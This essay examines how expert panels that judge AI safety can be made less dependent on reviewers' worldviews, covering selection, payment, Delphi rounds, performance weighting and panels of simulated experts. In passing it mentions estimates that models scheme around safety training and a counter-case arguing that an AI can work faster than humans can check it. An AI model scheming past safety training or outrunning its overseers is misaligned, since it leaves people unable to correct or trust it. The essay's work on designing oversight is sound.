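On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers complained that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause on its own if necessary. The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). By November 24 the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (2026).

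Agreement between people with such different worldviews looks like strong evidence, because they are unlikely to share the same blind spots. If a safety researcher and an accelerationist had separately examined Anthropic's test results and both concluded that its models were dangerous, their agreement would be much stronger evidence than agreement between two safety researchers.

But the signers may not have agreed about that. A safety researcher could sign because she expects Anthropic to lose control of a model. An accelerationist who thinks this fear is silly could sign because he believes the company uses it to win regulations that hurt its rivals. A third might have no view on either question but object to a broken promise.

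This could be the discursive dilemma in reverse. If a third of the signers held each of these reasons and rejected the other two, all of them would support the statement, but they would vote down every reason for it two to one. Real signers can hold several reasons at once, so their disagreement is probably less extreme.

Signature lists also include only the people who agreed to sign. Nobody knows how many people the organisers asked, or how many read the statement and decided not to sign. Someone could collect even a thousand signatures for many claims that most experts reject.

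The signers' most likely common ground is their complaint about Anthropic's conduct, and outsiders can check part of it without taking a position on extinction. The AI Safety Index's reviewers noticed the same retreat, and one wrote that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They also criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pledges, so the fault isn't unique to Anthropic.

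One signer was Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, whose index had ranked Anthropic first four months earlier, with a grade of only C+. Signing the statement was consistent with that ranking, because a company can have better safety practices than its competitors and still be unsafe. But a reader who sees only the statement could wrongly conclude that Anthropic is worse than its competitors.

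The organisers could learn much more by asking each signer what Anthropic would have to do to get them to withdraw their signature. If the safety researchers asked for a pause and the accelerationists asked the company to stop lobbying, the two groups would agree on very little beyond the sentence they signed.

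## Which panel designs reduce the effect of worldview?

A good panel design can make the verdict depend less on which reviewers the organiser picked, and show readers how much it still depends on that choice, but no design will make worldview irrelevant. Organisers can change how they choose reviewers, who pays them, when the reviewers talk to each other, how their estimates are combined into one verdict, and what the panel publishes.

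### Choosing the members

The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 is meant to stop officials from filling a committee with people who will tell them what they want to hear. It requires the membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". An agency that wants a committee's advice must write a charter, explain how it will achieve this balance, and normally let the public attend the meetings.

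The US Federal Advisory Committee Act requires committees to be fairly balanced in their points of view, but it doesn't define fair balance. The campaign group Public Citizen sued because a committee on microbes in food had no consumer advocates. Of the three appeal judges who ruled in 1989, one thought the committee was balanced enough, one thought it wasn't, and one thought courts had no workable way to decide. The Act also covers only committees that advise federal agencies, so it wouldn't apply to reviewers whom an AI company invites.

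The best evidence on balancing panels comes from medicine, where a mixed panel approved far fewer operations than a panel of surgeons. This shows that balance can change a verdict, but not that it makes the verdict more accurate. An agency can also satisfy a balance rule by choosing panel members who have different employers and home states but think alike.

Commercial arbitration often avoids having to define balance. Each side names one arbitrator, and those two choose a third, who chairs. But the nominees may behave like advocates, just as some forensic experts shifted their risk scores because they believed one side had hired them. If both nominees always back their own side, the chair decides alone. A panel whose chair is right 60% of the time is then right 60% of the time, whereas three independent reviewers of the same quality would reach the right majority verdict about 65% of the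 time. For an AI model, it is also unclear who should nominate the reviewer opposite the developer's. A researcher who worries about extinction and one who worries about biased hiring software would nominate very different people.

An organiser can publish a list of qualifications, find the people who meet them, and draw the panel by lot. This stops the organiser from picking friends, but it can still produce a lopsided panel. If lenient and strict reviewers each make up half of a large pool, a randomly drawn panel of nine will include at least seven of one kind about 18% of the time. To prevent this, the organiser can sort the pool by opinion and draw a fixed number from each group.

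Experts chosen by lot can also decline to take part. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to join. They didn't draw lots, but an organiser who did would also face refusals. If the experts most willing to spend weeks on AI risk are also the most worried about it, the panel will be more worried than the pool it was drawn from, even if the draw was fair.

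Conflict-of-interest rules exclude people who stand to gain from the verdict. Candidates declare their employers, clients and investments, and the organiser turns away anyone whose stake exceeds a set limit. This can exclude the people who know the most, so US agencies may grant a waiver when they need someone's expertise badly enough. The rules also don't exclude people who are enthusiastic about AI but have no financial stake in it.

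### Who pays the reviewer

Rules about qualifications and rotation can fail badly if the company under review still hires the reviewer. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors who measured factories' pollution needed relevant degrees, had to renew their certification every two years, and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But the plants chose and paid the auditors. The average fee, about $510, was less than a proper audit would have cost at most of the plants.

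Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned certified auditors to plants at random, and the plants had to accept them.
2. A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, about $960.
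3. Independent experts made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, the fund paid more to auditors whose readings had been more accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The changes cut that share by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

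Duflo and colleagues found that auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people.

The improvement was also incomplete. Under the new system, 39% of auditors' readings for soot and dust were just below the legal limit, compared with only 14% of the repeat measurements. Under the old system, the figures were 73% and 19%. Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, nobody can tell how much random assignment would achieve without the higher fee or the repeat visits.

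To copy this for AI, developers could pay into a common fund, and an outside body could assign reviewers to models. This would weaken the allegiance effect, though it wouldn't change what reviewers believe about AI. It would work better for things that someone else can measure again, such as how often a model helps with a forbidden request, than for estimates that nobody can check that way, such as a 2% chance of catastrophe.

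More scrutiny may not be enough by itself. In a separate part of the experiment, retired staff of the pollution regulator doubled inspections of some plants from about two to four a year. The policy report on the trial, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), gives preliminary results in which the regulator cited these plants for more violations but their pollution didn't fall significantly. There were still several steps between an inspection and a penalty. Developers might likewise ignore extra reviews that have no clear consequences.

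### Estimating alone before talking

Reviewers can still copy each other even if they are paid independently. The simplest remedy is to have each person write down an estimate before hearing anyone else's. The six people who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case each began by reading it alone and listing their concerns. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, they also recommend that reviewers form a view on the main risks before reading the developer's analysis.

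The Delphi method turns this into a longer procedure. Murray and colleagues used a version of it to estimate how much AI would help criminals extort small and medium-sized businesses with ransomware. For each question, nine experts privately gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, their confidence that the truth lay between those values, and their reasons. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop and privately estimated again. In a classic Delphi study, they would instead have seen only an anonymous summary of the answers. Superforecasters led the discussion to probe the experts' reasons, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

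Delphi has a fairly good record on questions with known answers. The psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. They found no consistent evidence that Delphi beat other structured methods.

A Delphi panel reduces conformity but doesn't remove it. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) reanalysed a ransomware study and found that a measure of spread among the experts fell from 0.73 in the first round to 0.55 in the second. The experts moved towards the panel's average but seldom mentioned it in their written reasons. Some may have been persuaded by a good argument, while others may just have felt uncomfortable disagreeing with the group.

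The choice of members still matters when a panel uses Delphi. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, two panels of cybersecurity experts estimated, over two rounds, how likely an attacker with AI help would be to develop working malware. Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the panels' estimates still differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points, with one panel consistently lower. A gap that large could reverse a verdict. This is only one pair of panels, but it is a rare case of two groups answering the same questions about AI risk.

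### A team told to argue against safety

When nearly everyone on a panel starts from the same prior, their private estimates will all be wrong in the same direction. An organiser can assign some people to argue that the system isn't safe. Barrett and colleagues propose doing this in stages. The team that writes the safety case first imagines that the case has failed and asks why. Colleagues who didn't help write it then look for more faults, and outsiders do the same after them. After each stage, the developer fixes what it can and records the remaining doubts.

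The reasoning comes from the courtroom. A defence lawyer and a prosecutor are biased in opposite directions, so a judge who hears both may learn more than from two people trying to be neutral. Barrett and colleagues also mention a missile defence system where outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved thought the reviewers had found it partly because they weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe.

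The DeepMind reviewers went beyond listing faults and developed three counter-cases. They brainstormed reasons why the safety argument might fail, then supported each of the most promising ones with its own evidence. In one counter-case, they argued that DeepMind relied too much on human oversight. An AI can work faster than people can check it, and tired or rushed supervisors tend to trust a machine's output. In another, they argued that testing a product is not enough if nobody examines the organisation that builds and runs it.

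Critics who write these out have to show how an objection would defeat the main claim, so weak objections are easier to spot. But this was one review without a comparison group, so nobody knows how many of these problems six ordinary reviewers would have found. Since such a team will always find something, the developer needs a chance to reply, and someone from neither team should judge the exchange. Even then, Barrett and colleagues leave open whether answering an objection should make a reader more confident than before it was raised, or just restore their earlier confidence.

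### Giving more weight to better estimators

The simplest way to combine the reviewers' estimates is to count everyone equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who specialises in risk, developed a method that gives more weight to people who have shown that they can judge how much they know.

Experts first answer "seed" questions from their field. The organiser knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. As Hanea and Nane (2021) explain in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, the weight is then

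weight ∝ calibration × information,

or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. Calibration is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. To calculate it, the organiser works out

2M × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

over the four bands, where M is the number of seed questions, sₖ is the share of true values that fell in band k, and pₖ is the share that should have. A chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom turns the result into a probability. Information measures how far an expert's answers are from spreading the probability evenly over everything possible, so narrow ranges usually score higher.

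Suppose three reviewers answer ten seed questions about AI. Hanea and Nane calculated the information scores below for typical wide and narrow ranges. The cut-off is 0.05.

| Reviewer | True values in each band | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 51% |
| Ben | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.14 | 49% |
| Cleo | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.21 | 0% |

Cleo gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true values fell outside them, when only one should have. Suppose the panel must then estimate what share of attacks will get past a model's safeguards. Ana expects 2%, Ben 4% and Cleo 20%. The combined estimate is 8.7% with equal weights and 3% with Cooke's weights. If the panel's limit were 5%, the model would fail with equal weights and pass with Cooke's. Cleo may be overconfident, or she may be the only one who has noticed a real weakness, but Cooke's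 formula gives her the same low weight in either case.

#### Does it beat equal weights?

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 32 of them when tested on the seed questions, which are the questions used to set the weights. In a harder test, the researchers set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and checked them on the rest. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times.

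However, the performance-weighted panels won on a score that multiplied calibration by information. On the held-back questions, they had only about 75% of the calibration score of equally weighted panels, but about twice the information score. They won by being more precise, although their probabilities were somewhat less reliable. A company scheduling maintenance might accept that trade, but a safety panel probably shouldn't, because an overly narrow range can leave out the disaster the panel is supposed to look for.

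Earlier tests had mixed results. According to Colson and Cooke, one researcher found that performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. They report that another team found a clear advantage in 28 studies but none when it looked at 40. Cooke argues that these tests were biased against his method. He has an interest in the answer, but others can check his data.

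Much of the benefit comes from combining several experts' judgments. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts in older studies had calibration scores below 0.05, compared with about 7% of the combined panels, a third of which used equal weights. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that asking experts for ranges and combining them with equal weights improved predictions by 29% over averaging their best guesses. Weighting the experts by performance raised the improvement to 58%.

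The organiser of a catastrophe panel can test members' accuracy with seed questions about things that will soon be known, such as next month's score on a cyberattack test, despite the usual objection that such a panel has no seed questions. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15, in the same form as the questions the panel was set up to answer, but warn that skill at one kind of estimate may not carry over to another. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, accuracy on short-range questions was unrelated to people's estimates of long-range risk. Weighting members by performance is therefore reasonable for forecasts of test results or small incidents, but equal weights are easier to defend for catastrophes.

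### What the panel publishes

A single agreed verdict is easy to act on, but it can hide both the reviewers' disagreement and the method used to combine their estimates. Suppose five reviewers put the chance of a disaster at 0.5% and four put it at 10%. The median is 0.5% and the mean is 4.7%. If the limit is 1%, the AI passes by the median and fails by the mean, so the panel could announce either verdict without any reviewer changing their mind.

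The choice of average can matter even more. Colson and Cooke point out that if one expert says 1% and another says 99%, the ordinary average is 50%, the geometric mean is about 10% and the harmonic mean is 2%.

Publishing every estimate, with or without names, avoids the problem. Murray and colleagues ran their risk model with one expert's full set of answers at a time, then pooled the runs, which kept the experts' disagreement in the final result. They hoped detailed numbers would help experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree". The first round of estimates is also worth publishing, because discussion narrows the spread even when no one has learned anything.

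The spread of views doesn't show why members disagree, so dissenters also need space to give their reasons. The chair of the first International AI Safety Report had to offer them a footnote or appendix. A published dissent can make the majority more careful, as it may on American courts, but it also lets a developer or campaigner quote whichever opinion suits them. Stating how many members hold each view makes that harder.

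Panels can also name their cruxes, the questions whose answers would change members' minds. Even the best crux in the 2023 adversarial collaboration would have closed only about 5% of the gap between the two sides, so naming cruxes probably won't bring agreement. It is more useful for deciding which test to run next.

Written reasons can also reveal that people were answering different questions. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study with language models, the models' estimates of the average ransom were much too low. According to the background sheet, 30% of victims pay, and the average payment is $550,000. Most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two figures to get $165,000 per attack, but the intended figure was the average per payment. With clearer wording, one model's estimate came within 6% of the human experts' median.

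### Panels made of language models

Using language models as the experts is appealing because few people understand both AI and a subject such as cyberattacks, and their time is expensive. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes a workshop whose participants thought human domain experts gave the most valid estimates but saw simulated experts as a possible supplement or replacement.

In the version that Barrett and colleagues proposed for safety cases in 2025, 50 copies of a small OpenAI model played roles such as economist or futurist. Each gave a probability, read a summary of everyone's answers and then answered again. The process stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final average gave more weight to simulated experts whose answers had changed least between rounds, which favours stubborn experts as well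 as those with good judgement.

This panel's probabilities were more accurate than those of the human forecasters on Metaculus on 100 questions about events after the model's training data ended. Barrett and colleagues then applied the panel to doubts about a safety case. It gave a 67% chance that developers have too little incentive to shut a model down, and a 19% chance that models scheme their way around safety training. Ten repeat runs gave similar answers, which suggests the procedure is stable, but the runs could all share the same mistake.

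Lorenz and Fritz tested newer models more thoroughly. They hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a panel of five simulated experts to predict it from the other agents' scores. The two leading models' predictions were off by about five percentage points on average. But the ranges the simulated experts considered plausible contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

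Giving the simulated experts different personas added little variety. In the first round of the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the personas had seen each other's answers, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between models hardly changed, at 4.4. A panel of five personas on one model therefore provides little more variety than a single reviewer.

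The choice of model can also shift the verdict in either direction. In Murray and colleagues' study, experts simulated by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated a lower total risk than the human experts did, and with more confidence, especially for more capable AI. Lorenz and Fritz found that Claude Opus 4.1 tended to give higher estimates than people did. A developer could run several models and publish only the most reassuring result, or use its own model to help judge its own safety case. Simulated panels are better suited to finding ambiguous questions and showing which evidence an estimate depends on, and they can do this in an afternoon.

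### False balance, gatekeepers and delay

Critics worry that balanced panels give weak views more credibility than they deserve. If 95% of qualified people hold one opinion and an organiser gives each side half the seats, readers will think the field is evenly divided. This is a serious problem when the evidence is strong. An organiser can reduce it by publishing how common each view is in the pool of qualified people and by asking every panel member to defend an estimate against the same evidence. Experts' estimates of catastrophic risk from AI range from far below 1% to above 30%, so leaving out either end would be harder to justify than including both.

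Under any procedure, somebody must decide which views count and who is qualified. In a random draw, whoever writes the list of candidates makes that decision. But the organiser can publish the criteria before anyone knows which model is under review, and let different bodies write the list, draw the names and pay the reviewers. A person who wanted to rig the result would then need help from several others.

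Diverse panels are also slow. Lorenz and Fritz put a typical three-round Delphi study at three to four months, and the DeepMind review took about four person-months. METR had only ten business days to run its own tests on Anthropic's September model. Much of the work doesn't depend on the model, so a standing pool could settle definitions, training and seed questions in advance. The DeepMind reviewers noted that, with closer contact, they could have sent the safety case back early and asked for the missing information before reviewing it further.

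### A design for a frontier model

An organiser could combine the better-supported parts of these designs. Suppose a developer wants to release a model, and a panel must estimate how likely outsiders are to use it to cause more than $1 billion of cyber damage within a year.

1. A regulator fixes the question, the risk threshold and the reviewers' access before any tests begin. Simulated experts try the question out to expose ambiguous wording.
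2. Developers pay into a common fund, which pays every reviewer the same fee.
3. The organiser asks everyone in a qualified pool, with no current financial ties to AI companies, for their prior. It sorts them into low, middle and high thirds and draws three people from each.
4. The nine reviewers read the evidence alone. Each records an estimate, a range, reasons, and how much more likely the results would be from a safe model than from a dangerous one.
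5. A separate team writes a counter-case, and the developer answers it in writing. An independent laboratory repeats a random 20% of the developer's tests.
6. The reviewers see each other's anonymous answers, discuss them and privately estimate again.
7. The organiser publishes both rounds, an equally weighted average, any dissents and the main cruxes. The regulator compares the average with the threshold it set at the start.

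At ten working days each, nine reviewers would need about four and a half person-months, not counting work by the counter-case team or the laboratory. A second panel, drawn the same way, would show how much the verdict still depends on which reviewers are drawn.

| Part of the design | Tested on AI or borrowed? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment and central payment | Borrowed | Pollution audits in Gujarat |
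| Repeating a random sample of tests | Borrowed | The same trial |
| Mixing members with different views | Borrowed | Medical panels and American courts |
| Private estimates in two rounds | Tested, but not for accuracy | Nine experts on AI-assisted ransomware |
| Counter-case | Tested once, without a comparison group | The DeepMind review |
| Simulated experts to check wording | Tested | The repeat of the ransomware study |
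| Naming cruxes | Tested, with little convergence | The 2023 adversarial collaboration |
| Publishing dissents | Borrowed | American courts |

Candidates could game the draw by pretending to hold whichever prior is rarer in the pool. Comparing each candidate's stated prior with their earlier writing would catch some of this. The developer's control of the model is a harder problem. Gujarat's auditors could take a reading at the chimney, but AI reviewers see only what the developer lets them see. Paying reviewers from a common fund can end their financial dependence on the developer, but they still need its cooperation. The regulator therefore has to settle their access before the developer knows who they are.
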